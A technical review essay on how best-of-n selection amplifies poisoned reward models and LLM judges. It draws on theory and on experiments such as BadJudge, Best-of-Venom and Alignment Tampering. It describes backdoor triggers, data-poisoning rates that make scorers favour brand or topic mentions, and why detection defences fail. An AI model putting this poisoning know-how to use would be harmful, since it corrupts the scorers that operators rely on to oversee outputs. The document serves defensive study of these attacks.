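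Yano and colleagues tested the theory with six reward models on 2,878 pairs, each consisting of a problem and a model that generated 10,000 answers to it. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and incorrect answers had the larger spread, which for normally distributed scores is the condition for accuracy to eventually fall as n grows. But accuracy often starts to fall only when n is far larger than is practical. With one 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192. Even in the subset where selection eventually did harm, accuracy rose from 15.7% at n = 32 to 16.2% at n = 256 before dropping to 4.9% at n = 8,192. The researchers also used n* in an early-stopping rule.

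The argument about tails needs only two groups with different score distributions, so it also applies to target responses and ordinary answers. Assuming a constant bonus leaves out the risk that poisoning may work unevenly, widening the spread of target scores by giving some target responses a large bonus and others none or even a penalty. Suppose ordinary scores are standard normal and target scores have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5. A target response then wins exactly half of its pairwise comparisons with ordinary answers, so the scorer looks neutral, but at n = 32 the amplification factor is already 3.1.

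### Growth in reward and growth in quality

Some theorems about heavy tails concern the score of the output, and others concern its true quality. The difference matters for poisoning.

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus an error and ask what happens to quality among answers whose reward exceeds a rising threshold. This is close to what best-of-n does as n grows. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the average quality of those answers falls back to the policy's average. An extreme reward then almost always reflects an extreme error. If the error is independent and its tail thins out faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound. (Kwa and colleagues also have a theorem that needs no independence, on policies that earn a huge average reward while staying close to the base policy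 in KL divergence. That one is about reward and leaves quality open.)

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) bound how much best-of-n can raise the average reward. They describe the tail with a number θ, where the chance of a reward beyond t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant, for some scale K. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and smaller values mean heavier tails. The average reward then rises by at most order (log n)^(1/θ). Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe failures that KL-regularised training can suffer when rewards are heavy-tailed. The result does not cover Pareto scores, because their tail is heavier than any positive θ allows.

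The bound limits the score the scorer assigns and doesn't directly limit the share of target responses. With exponential scores, the average best score among ordinary answers rises from 4.1 at n = 32 to 7.5 at n = 1,000, while the amplification factor stays at 2.7. With normal scores, the average best score rises only from 2.1 to 3.2 over the same range, but the amplification factor triples. An operator who sees the average winning score grow slowly can therefore infer little about poisoning.

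Kwa and colleagues' results on quality don't transfer either, because a poisoned error is not independent. It depends on the answer's content, which may also affect quality. Independence might still hold within the target answers and within the ordinary ones, but the theorems don't determine how the output divides between the two groups.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show how much this assumption matters. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) When quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, correlation between them changes how fast quality rises under selection but doesn't stop it. In another example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when quality is low. Selection then drives quality to its minimum, not just back to the average, and does so faster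 when the error's tail is lighter. A poisoned scorer that gives its bonus to bad answers also tends to make the error larger when quality is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi did not model an attacker, and they leave adversarial settings to future work.

### Why measured quality need not fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on too much selection. Human ratings were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", quality. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons, and used the smaller models to select answers by best-of-n.

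As n grew, gold quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the policy, the gain in gold quality followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the extension was a real prediction. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores.

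The smaller models had made these errors without any attack. Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors can't explain the fall. With such errors, expected true quality rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score, so part of the rise in score is noise, but selection never lowers quality. The errors must have followed another distribution or depended on quality.

The more recent *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fits a different curve. It used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion to select. In its law, the gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. Beyond a certain n, the gain stops growing because the preference data limit it. The law assumes that labels reflect the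 gold reward, perhaps with random noise, so it does not bound the effect of dishonest labels.

Average quality can keep rising with n even when the reward score is poisoned. Suppose the clean score measures quality perfectly and is standard normal. The policy writes target responses 1% of the time, and they are as good as other answers on average. Poisoning adds 1 point to their scores. At n = 1,000, target responses make up about 15% of outputs. When one displaces a better answer, quality falls by at most 1 point, so the average loss is at most about 0.15. A clean scorer would have raised average quality from 0 to 3.2. The poisoned one still raises it above 3, so a plot of quality against n would rise and look normal.

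The loss is small because the bonus is small and praising a brand doesn't necessarily make an answer worse in other respects. A gold reward model whose score doesn't depend on brand mentions wouldn't detect the bias.

With other targets, average quality does eventually fall as n grows. Suppose the target is a useless answer with a quality of −3, and the bonus is so large that it always wins. With the same 1% sampling rate, average quality peaks at about 1.1 near n = 10 and is about −1 at n = 100. This curve has the same general shape as Gao and colleagues', so a decline isn't enough to tell an attack from ordinary error.

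An operator who chooses n at the peak of measured quality would limit the damage from the useless answer, because that peak comes early. In the brand example, quality is still rising at n = 1,000, so the operator would choose the largest n available, which also gives users the most target responses.

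## Pass/fail verifiers and judges with coarse scores

With an unbounded score, a large enough bonus lifts a target response above every rival. With a pass/fail verifier, the highest score is a pass. Poisoning can make a target response pass, but it then ties with every other passing answer, and the system has to choose among them, usually at random.

Let g be the probability that an ordinary answer passes, and suppose that every target response passes. The share of all draws that pass is then s = p + (1 − p)g, and

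P(the output is a target response) = (p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

The factor in square brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes. The factor p/s is the share of target responses among passing responses, and the rate of target responses in the output levels off at that share as n grows. Iyengar (2026) proves the same formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, with correct answers in place of target responses.

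The table shows the share of outputs that are target responses when the policy writes them 1% of the time.

| Ordinary answers that pass | n = 4 | n = 32 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 23.8% | 43.5% | 50.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 27.1% | 60.9% | 91.0% |

If half of the ordinary answers pass, the limit is 2%, and four draws are enough to get close to it. If one in a thousand passes, the limit is 91%, but getting close takes hundreds of draws.

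The amplification factor can't exceed 1/s, and an operator can estimate s from logs without knowing what the attacker wants. If a verifier passes 40% of the candidates for a prompt, it can't make any kind of answer more than 2.5 times as common on that prompt. When few answers pass, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is a more useful ceiling on the target's share. A bound in Iyengar implies that the share falls short of this ceiling by at most n × g.

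All of this assumes a neutral tie-break. Returning the first passing answer is as safe as choosing at random, because the draws are independent and their order carries no information. But if a poisoned second scorer breaks the ties and always scores target responses higher, those responses win every tie and the full worst case returns. Anthropic's coding result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a two-step system that used a second scorer to choose among the passing answers.

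### Hard prompts are the most exposed

A planted pass has the most influence on prompts where ordinary answers rarely pass, because few of them tie with it. Calculating the limit from an average pass rate misses this. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with 50% of ordinary answers passing, and half are hard, with 0.1% passing. The average pass rate is about 25%, which gives a limit of 3.9%. The true limit is the average of the limits for easy and hard prompts, 2% and 91%, or about 46%.

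Several recent studies of false positives under best-of-n support the same conclusion. No attacker planted the errors, so the studies show how selection treats an undeserved pass but not how many such passes an attacker could arrange.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the ceiling for a verifier that passes every correct answer and a fraction α of the wrong ones. The accuracy of best-of-n levels off at p/(p + (1 − p)α), where p is now the share of correct answers. Rejecting correct answers does less harm, because if no wrong answer ever passes, extra draws eventually make up for the rejections.

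In the poisoning case, target responses take the place of correct answers, and their share falls as more ordinary answers pass. A stricter verifier therefore improves ordinary accuracy but also gives a planted pass more influence. Agrawal and colleagues had no reason to consider this trade-off, since they were not studying attacks.

Agrawal and colleagues tested process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in a benchmark called PRMBench. They attribute the problem partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, a common training set, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of full solutions are. Retraining the model on pairs of good and bad steps cut the share of wrong steps it accepted to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. If whole answers had these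 error rates and 20% of answers were correct, the accuracy limit would rise from 26% to 32%. In their best-of-n tests, the team added up the scores of all candidates that shared a final answer, so the results don't measure the limit for simply picking the top-scoring candidate.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested plain selection on 512 grade-school mathematics problems, with 32 answers each from a 1-billion-parameter model. Single answers were right 20.9% of the time, and a perfect verifier raised this to 77.2%. When Hou flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53.1%. The formula would predict about 70% if every problem were equally difficult, and a mixture of easy and hard problems would be expected to give a lower result. On 23% of the problems, all 32 answers were wrong, and with a 10% flip rate there is a 97% chance that at least one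 of them passes.

Hou also tried a verifier that checked only the format of the answer. Accuracy was 21.3%, about the same as with no selection. In a separate test of the same model and prompt, 94% of answers had the right format. A verifier that passes 94% of answers can make any kind of answer at most 1.06 times as common as it was before selection.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement on hard prompts in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing answer. Human experts then rechecked a sample of the passing answers.

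| Attempts needed | False positives, human experts | False positives, 32B model as judge | False positives, 72B model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The rise occurs because problems that need more attempts tend to be harder. If the verifier's error rates are fixed, every passing answer to a given problem is equally likely to be wrong, whether it was drawn early or late. Suppose a verifier passes all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. When half of the answers to a problem are correct, about 5% of the passing answers are wrong, but when only 2% are correct, 71% are wrong. The 32B judge found only about half as many errors as the human experts, and the 72B judge found about a quarter as many. An operator who audits a verifier with another model may therefore greatly underestimate its errors.

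In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) reach a similar result with a graded score. They trained a reward model on choices that included rejecting every answer, so that a score above zero means "acceptable". A false acceptance is a winning answer that scores above zero but is unacceptable. In a test on film reviews, false acceptances rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, while average true quality improved.

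They attribute this to prompts where acceptable answers are rare. If the number of acceptable candidates is fixed, adding an unacceptable one can only raise the chance of a false acceptance. More draws also add acceptable candidates, but too few to compensate on a hard prompt. A calibrated threshold cut the false acceptances to 63. The experiment was small, with a policy of 270 million parameters and a sentiment classifier standing in for human preferences.

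### Judges with a few score levels

Language models acting as judges often give scores from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. Iyengar proves that with a fixed set of score levels and random tie-breaking, accuracy approaches, as n grows, the share of correct answers among those at the highest level any answer reaches. The effect of poisoning therefore depends mainly on how often ordinary answers get the top score. If 20% of ordinary answers and all target responses score 5 out of 5, a target sampled 1% of the time can make up at most 4.8% of outputs.

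Ties are common even on fine scales. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers, about four per prompt. Two or more answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts with a pass/fail verdict, 60–66% with a 1–5 rating and 40–47% with a 0–100 score. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values on the 0–100 scale, mostly multiples of five. Adjusted for how often each value appeared, that is equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels.

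Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found even more ties when a GPT-5 judge chose the best of 4 responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge used about 20 distinct scores, and two or more responses shared the top score on 99% of prompts. Its choices captured only 21% of the quality gain that perfect choices would have achieved over random ones.

Such ties limit the effect of poisoning when they occur at the maximum score, because a bonus can then only add the target response to the tie. Frequent ties below the maximum make a small bonus more effective, because raising the target response by one step puts it ahead of every tied answer. For example, if the leading answers are tied at 90 out of 100, a five-point bonus puts a target response that also deserved 90 alone in first place.

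Asking the judge to compare answers directly removes most ties. In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, it cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. This is a clear improvement with an unpoisoned judge, but with a poisoned one it also removes the score ceiling, so a target response can beat an excellent answer rather than only tie with it.

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that at least six of eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges lowered the accuracy limit on 61% of those problems, but raised it on 86% of a set of graduate-level science questions.

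The pass rate also changes with the policy. Iyengar found that, on a fixed set of programming tests, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. An operator who replaces the policy therefore needs to measure s again.

### BadJudge: experiments with a poisoned judge

Tong and colleagues did plant errors in their *BadJudge* experiments, which *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes as the first formal study of backdoors in language-model judges. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The main judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on 100,000 examples to give scores from 1 to 5. The researchers poisoned 10% of its training data and had it score a second model's answers to 80 prompts, all containing the trigger.

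They compared three levels of access to the judge's training data. Minimal access (the web-page route) covers only the text of some examples, partial access adds their labels, and full access adds the choice of which examples to poison. The table gives the results for a rare-word trigger.

| Access | Mean score, clean judge | Mean score, poisoned judge | Top score given, clean judge | Top score given, poisoned judge |
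|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 | 2.33 | 0% | 1.25% |
| Partial | 1.35 | 2.96 | 0% | 25.0% |
| Full | 1.51 | 4.90 | 0% | 93.8% |

Under full access, poisoning 1% of the training data made the judge give the top score 81.2% of the time. The detailed results in the same paper give 76.3%, a difference of four answers out of 80. With 10% of the data poisoned, the judge agreed exactly with GPT-4o-mini on 45.0% of clean answers, compared with 42.5% before poisoning, so a routine check of agreement would not have revealed the attack.

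Tong and colleagues conclude that the damage grows with access, but some of their results don't fit. A trigger based on writing style earned the top score 85.0% of the time with partial access and 62.5% with full access. For a judge that compares two answers, full access with the rare-word trigger raised the adversary's win rate from 22.5% to 95.0%, while the style and sentence-structure triggers left it at 10% or less.

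The ceiling on scores would have offered little protection here. In the rare-word tests, the clean judge gave none of the 80 answers a 5, so an answer that the poisoned judge raised to 5 would have tied with almost no others. The tests also included a judge poisoned to give a competitor the lowest score, which it did in 96% to 100% of cases under full access. In best-of-n, lowering the scores of ordinary answers would have a similar effect to a bonus, because fewer of them would reach the top score.

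A separate experiment tested document reranking, where a model orders passages by how well they answer a search query. Tong and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of the 200,000 passages used to train a small BERT model. On 6,980 test queries, the poisoned model ranked the attacker's document first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the clean model. Only one document can rank first, so the attacker's document did not share the top place with other good ones.

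The candidate model always wrote the trigger, and in the reranking test the attacker supplied the document, so the sampling rate was in effect 100% and the limit that a clean policy places on best-of-n did not apply. If a clean policy instead wrote target responses 1% of the time, the poisoned judge gave 93.8% of them a 5, and no ordinary answer got a 5, between 26% and 27.5% of outputs would be target responses at n = 32. If 10% of ordinary answers also scored 5, the share would be about 8%.

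Even a 1% rate is too high an estimate for the rare-word trigger, because a clean policy would almost never write that word by chance. A particular style or sentence structure is much more likely to appear in ordinary answers. Those triggers are therefore more relevant for an operator who controls the policy, even though they were usually weaker in the full-access tests.

### Averaging weights and other defences

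Tong and colleagues' most successful defence was to average the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model, one to give 1–5 scores and one to compare pairs. Under full access, the averaged judge gave the top score 0% of the time, down from 93.8%, and the mean score fell from 4.90 to 1.62. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Averaging needs no further training once both judges exist.

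The defence was much weaker when the averaged model compared pairs. The adversary's win rate fell only from 95.0% to 58.8%, still well above the 22.5% under a clean judge. When the adversary had minimal access, its win rate rose from 31.2% to 46.2%. Tong and colleagues say the method works by diluting the planted behaviour, but both of the models they averaged were poisoned, so it isn't obvious why dilution should remove the effect completely for scores and only partly for pairs. An operator who can't tell whether either model is clean shouldn't rely on the 0% figure.

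An attacker may also anticipate averaging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a backdoor in language models rather than judges. It still worked more than 87.5% of the time when two or three models were averaged, but failed completely with seven.

Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the top-score rate under full access from 93.8% to 6.25%, but this method requires data the operator can trust, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini dropped to 35.0%. Putting five worked examples of careful grading in the prompt reduced the rate only to 75.0%.

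Tong and colleagues also tested three methods for detecting triggers in the answers, and none was practical. The first looks for words that make a text less predictable. It flagged 93.75% of answers with the rare-word trigger but also 82.5% of answers without a trigger, so at n = 32 it would discard all but five or six ordinary candidates. For the style trigger, it flagged 81.25% of answers both with and without the trigger, which is no better than discarding candidates at random. The second looks for contradictions between the judge's written reasons and its score. It caught 26% to 66% of answers with a trigger but also flagged 77.5% of those without one. The third looks for words that abruptly change a model's internal activity. It raised false alarms on only 20% of answers, but it missed every rare-word and style trigger.

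## What the Best-of-Venom experiments measured

In 2024 Baumgärtner and colleagues ran the first experiment on poisoned preference data and best-of-n. Unlike in the judge experiments of Tong and colleagues, the policy did not always produce a target response, and the researchers counted how often it did. The title, *Best-of-Venom*, refers to best-of-n as a training method rather than as reranking. Most of the results come from a policy that the team retrained three times on answers selected by a poisoned scorer. That policy's first fine-tuning data also contained target responses, and only one test isolates the scorer's effect.

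The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and the reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, with 3 billion. Both belong to a family that Google released in 2022, so they are old by the standards of late 2026. Baumgärtner and colleagues expected other models to behave similarly but did not test any outside that family.

### Twenty-four attacks

Each attack combined one of six subjects (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees or Shell) with a positive or negative tone. The team tried all 12 combinations on two public datasets. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains about 349,000 comparisons of Reddit replies, in which users' votes decide which reply counts as better. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, records people's choices between two answers from an AI assistant, and the team used a subset of about 44,000 comparisons.

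The team made target responses by having PaLM 2, a 2023 Google language model, rewrite good answers to mention the subject in the chosen tone. At least half of the added pairs ranked a target response above an ordinary answer. The rest trained the scorer to tell the chosen tone from the wrong one. The added pairs came to 1% of SHP and 4.6% of HH-RLHF. Target responses also made up 5.1% of the policy's first fine-tuning data on SHP and 2.3% on HH-RLHF.

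The team then ran three rounds of iterated best-of-n training. In each round, the policy generated 32 answers per prompt, the poisoned reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Every run used n = 32, so the study has no data on how the effect changes with n.

### What the scorers learned

Poisoning had almost no effect on the usual quality check, accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs. On HH-RLHF, the reward models matched the human label 71.8% of the time both before and after poisoning. On SHP, they matched it 72.6% of the time before and 72.7% after.

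The change appeared when the team paired each target response with the answer that people had originally preferred.

| Dataset and tone | Clean scorer ranks the target response higher | Poisoned scorer ranks the target response higher |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

Poisoned scorers produced similar figures on the two datasets, but clean scorers did not. On HH-RLHF, a clean scorer usually ranked the target response lower, so poisoning reversed the usual ranking. On SHP, the clean scorer already ranked the target response higher about two-thirds of the time, perhaps because PaLM 2's prose is more polished than the average Reddit user's. If a scorer ranks suspicious answers first 90% of the time, part of that rate may therefore not be due to poisoning, and only a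 comparison with a clean scorer can show how much.

The team also checked whether the scorers had learned the name or just the style of the rewritten answers. They replaced each subject with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola or BP for Shell. The share of comparisons these answers won under the poisoned scorers fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP. The name clearly mattered, but some of the bonus seems to have extended to answers about the substitutes. Their 63.8% win rate on HH-RLHF was still well above the 22% that the original target responses had won under the clean scorer, although the comparison is imperfect because the clean scorer did not rate the versions with substitutes. If the bonus does extend to substitutes, a poisoned scorer overrates a wider class of answers than the attacker intended, which makes the error more damaging but also easier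 to find for someone who doesn't know the exact target.

Using a smaller reward model did not reliably protect against the poisoning. The smaller model favoured target responses 90.2% of the time on SHP, about the same as the larger one, and 73.6% of the time on HH-RLHF. Halving the number of poisoned pairs on HH-RLHF lowered the larger model's rate only from 87.8% to 86.2%.

### What happened to the policy

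Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of target responses tended to rise over the rounds and reached at least 10% after the third. By that standard 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, 11 of the 12 positive ones and seven of the 12 negative ones. Nine attacks, all positive, ended with target responses on at least 95% of prompts. (The paper counts ten. The extra one is positive Shell on SHP, where 95.2% of answers mentioned the company but only 93.4% did so in a positive tone.)

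The small negative figures are approximate because PaLM 2 classified the tone of each mention and made some errors. When the team checked 480 outputs by hand, PaLM 2's labels were correct 90.2% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for negative attacks on HH-RLHF.

Results near 100% would also be easy to notice, because the policy brought up the subject even when the prompt had nothing to do with it. The researchers call this over-aggressive. A real attacker would probably want the policy to mention the subject less often, and only in response to relevant prompts.

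These five attacks show how much the outcomes varied. The second column gives the poisoned scorer's preference for target responses over good ordinary answers, and the others give the share of target responses at each stage.

| Attack | Scorer preference | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, positive, SHP | 94.6% | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Coca Cola, positive, SHP | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
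| Refugees, positive, HH-RLHF | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Coca Cola, negative, HH-RLHF | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Shell, negative, SHP | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The Pfizer and Coca Cola attacks on SHP had almost equally strong scorers, but the Pfizer attack took over the policy in a single round while the Coca Cola attack had little effect. The obvious explanation is that the starting rate was nine times higher for Pfizer.

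But the starting rate can't be the whole explanation. Positive refugees on HH-RLHF began at 3.1%, slightly below Coca Cola's 3.2%, with a scorer of about the same strength, and still reached 99.7%. So the starting rate and the scorer's preference in pairs don't predict the result, even together.

The observed shares were well below those from a rough calculation. If target and ordinary scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, and fine-tuning reproduces the selected share exactly, a scorer preference of 95.4% should raise a share of 3.1% to about 45% in one round with n = 32. The refugees attack reached 20.2%. For Coca Cola on SHP, the same calculation gives about 43%, but the observed share was 3.8%.

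Part of the shortfall may come from the texts used in the pairwise test. PaLM 2 wrote those target responses, but during training the scorer ranked answers from FLAN-T5. A clumsy mention of Coca Cola from a weaker model may not get the same bonus as a fluent one. The pairwise test also provides little information about the upper tail of the scores, which matters most at n = 32. Scoring answers from the policy in use would better predict the effect of reranking.

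### The test closest to reranking

One experiment kept the candidates fixed and changed only the scorer. The team had a clean reward model rank the answers that the policy wrote at each stage, then compared its choices with the poisoned model's. They did not train the policy on the clean model's choices.

After the first fine-tuning and again after round 1, the clean scorer picked few of the target responses among the candidates, while the poisoned scorer preferred them. The clean scorer began to select them often only when most candidates mentioned the subject. Because both scorers ranked the same answers, the early difference must come from the scorer.

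By the later stages, retraining has left a defender with fewer options. If nearly all the candidates are target responses, even an unbiased scorer has to return one, so replacing the scorer no longer helps. Baumgärtner and colleagues see this result as a reason to train the scorer and the policy on data from separate sources.

In this test, the first fine-tuning probably made the policy write target responses more often than a clean one would. The experiments pair a poisoned policy with both a poisoned scorer and a clean one, but they never pair a clean policy with a poisoned scorer, which is the attack that most concerns someone who reranks answers from a clean policy. The paper's conclusions about an attacker who can reach only the scorer are extrapolated from the other combinations.

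### How far to trust the two thresholds

The first of the two numbers behind that extrapolation is a scorer preference of 82.8%, which the paper describes as a lower bound for success. Three of the four attacks below it failed. The fourth, negative Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, succeeded with a preference of 71.4%, an exception the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. Of the 20 attacks at or above 82.8%, 17 succeeded. The other three failed with preferences of 87.1%, 91.6% and 94.0%, so a high preference was usually necessary for success but not sufficient.

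The second number is the starting rate of 5.3% discussed earlier. All 12 attacks that started above it succeeded, but so did six of the 12 that started at or below it:

| Attack | Start | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees, positive, HH-RLHF | 3.1% | 99.7% |
| Refugees, negative, SHP | 3.0% | 16.4% |
| Planned Parenthood, negative, HH-RLHF | 2.4% | 75.2% |
| Antifa, negative, HH-RLHF | 1.9% | 55.7% |
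| Shell, negative, HH-RLHF | 1.5% | 52.2% |
| Coca Cola, negative, HH-RLHF | 0.8% | 11.2% |

The 5.3% figure is the highest starting rate among the failed attacks, and it comes from the negative Shell attack on SHP. On HH-RLHF, the only two failures started at 0.3% and 0.6%, and every attack that started at 0.8% or more succeeded. Because the boundary differs this much between two datasets, it can't serve as a general safety limit. Both thresholds come from the 24 attacks they describe, and the team did not test them on new ones.

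The paper is also inconsistent about what the 5.3% counts. The discussion of the threshold refers to how often the fine-tuned policy "samples" the subject, which suggests a share of all answers drawn. The main figure and a footnote present the same data as shares of top-ranked answers, each chosen from 32 by the poisoned scorer.

Target responses made up 2.3% of the fine-tuning data on HH-RLHF and 5.1% on SHP, and a policy trained on those data for one pass should write target responses at roughly the same rates. The reported starting figures for the positive attacks average 9.6% and 19%, about four times as high on both datasets, as one would expect if they were measured after selection. Sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step could also have shifted the rates, so the gap isn't proof, but the figures seem more likely to be shares of top-ranked answers.

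The difference is large for a defender. If 5.3% is a share of top-ranked answers at n = 32, the underlying sampling rate could be as low as 0.17%. An operator who finds that a policy produces a target response in 1% of samples therefore can't assume that this rate is safely below the threshold.

On the same reading, the starting column would measure the effect of a single reranking pass. If the policy copied the shares in its fine-tuning data, the amplification factor was about 4 for the positive attacks. For the negative attacks, it was about 1.2 on SHP and 0.5 on HH-RLHF, where target responses appeared in the output less often than the policy presumably wrote them. These factors are well below the worst case, which at those sampling rates would be about 23 on HH-RLHF and 16 on SHP.

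### How retraining compounds selection

A single pass of best-of-n can't make a target response more than n times as common. Retraining removes that limit because each round starts from the rate the previous round produced.

In the ideal case for an attacker, the scorer ranks every target response first and fine-tuning reproduces the selected share exactly. One round then changes the chance of a miss from 1 − p to (1 − p)ⁿ. The next round raises that result to the power n again, so after k rounds

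1 − pₖ = (1 − p₀)^(nᵏ),

where p₀ is the starting rate and pₖ the rate after round k. Two rounds at n = 32 have the same effect as a single pass with 1,024 draws, and three rounds the same effect as one with 32,768.

| Starting rate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 64.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 96.2% |

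A target response that the policy writes once in 10,000 answers would hardly matter in a single pass, but it could dominate the output after three rounds.

The positive refugees attack followed this pattern, but more slowly. Starting from 3.1%, the share would reach 63.5% after one round and over 99.9% after two in the ideal case. The observed shares were 20.2% after one round, 78.6% after two and 99.7% after three. With an imperfect scorer, the attacker needed about one extra round.

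The comparison holds whether the reported figures are sampling rates or shares of top-ranked answers. If they are sampling rates, each figure is the share selected in the previous round. If they are shares of top-ranked answers, each figure results from selecting among answers whose sampling rate was the previous figure. Both readings give the same sequence when fine-tuning copies the selected share exactly, so we can't tell from the sequence which reading is right.

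The first round raised the share in all 24 attacks, by a factor of between 1.2 and 7, and at least doubled it in 16. After that the attacks diverged. For Negative Shell on SHP, the share rose from 5.3% to 6.6% and then fell to 3.0%, a drop too large to be sampling error on about 2,100 test prompts. The scorer was the same throughout, so the answers must have changed. Presumably ordinary answers came to score higher as training went on, without a matching rise for answers that mentioned Shell. A target response that becomes less common in one round starts the next from a lower rate, so declines can compound as well as gains.

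### Direct evidence on the effect of n

No published study appears to have run the experiment that would answer the main question, which is to test a deliberately poisoned scorer at several values of n with a clean, fixed policy. Nobody appears to have repeated Baumgärtner and colleagues' full experiment with current models either. *PoisonBench* followed their approach by poisoning 3% of HH-RLHF to promote mentions of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, but did not use reranking.

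The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), which reports experiments that kept a policy fixed and raised n from 1 to 16. The researchers had trained the policy, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, to write good answers that kept mentioning "AI" and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the higher-ranked answer contained the keyword in 41% of the resulting preference pairs, and only the lower-ranked answer did in 0.12%. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and used it as the scorer.

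In the main experiment, the share of selected answers with the keyword rose from 20% at n = 1 to 60% at n = 16. The policy in that experiment was more likely to use the keyword when the prompt contained a certain common phrase. A second policy used the keyword at about the same rate on all prompts, which makes its results easier to compare with the worst case.

| n | Observed share | Worst-case ceiling |
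|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The observed shares stay below the ceiling but follow it fairly closely. With a starting rate this high, almost any consistent preference will bring the share near 100% by n = 16, so the table provides little evidence about targets that the policy writes 1% of the time or less. Hahm and colleagues found the same upward trend for nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike.

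The larger difficulty is that these pairs were labelled correctly. Answers with the keyword were better, so even an unpoisoned reward model should pick them more often as n grows. Hahm and colleagues confirmed this with four reward models that had no connection to their data. With the main policy's answers, these models selected the keyword more often as n increased, even though they ranked the version with "AI" higher only 13% to 30% of the time when two answers differed mainly in the keyword.

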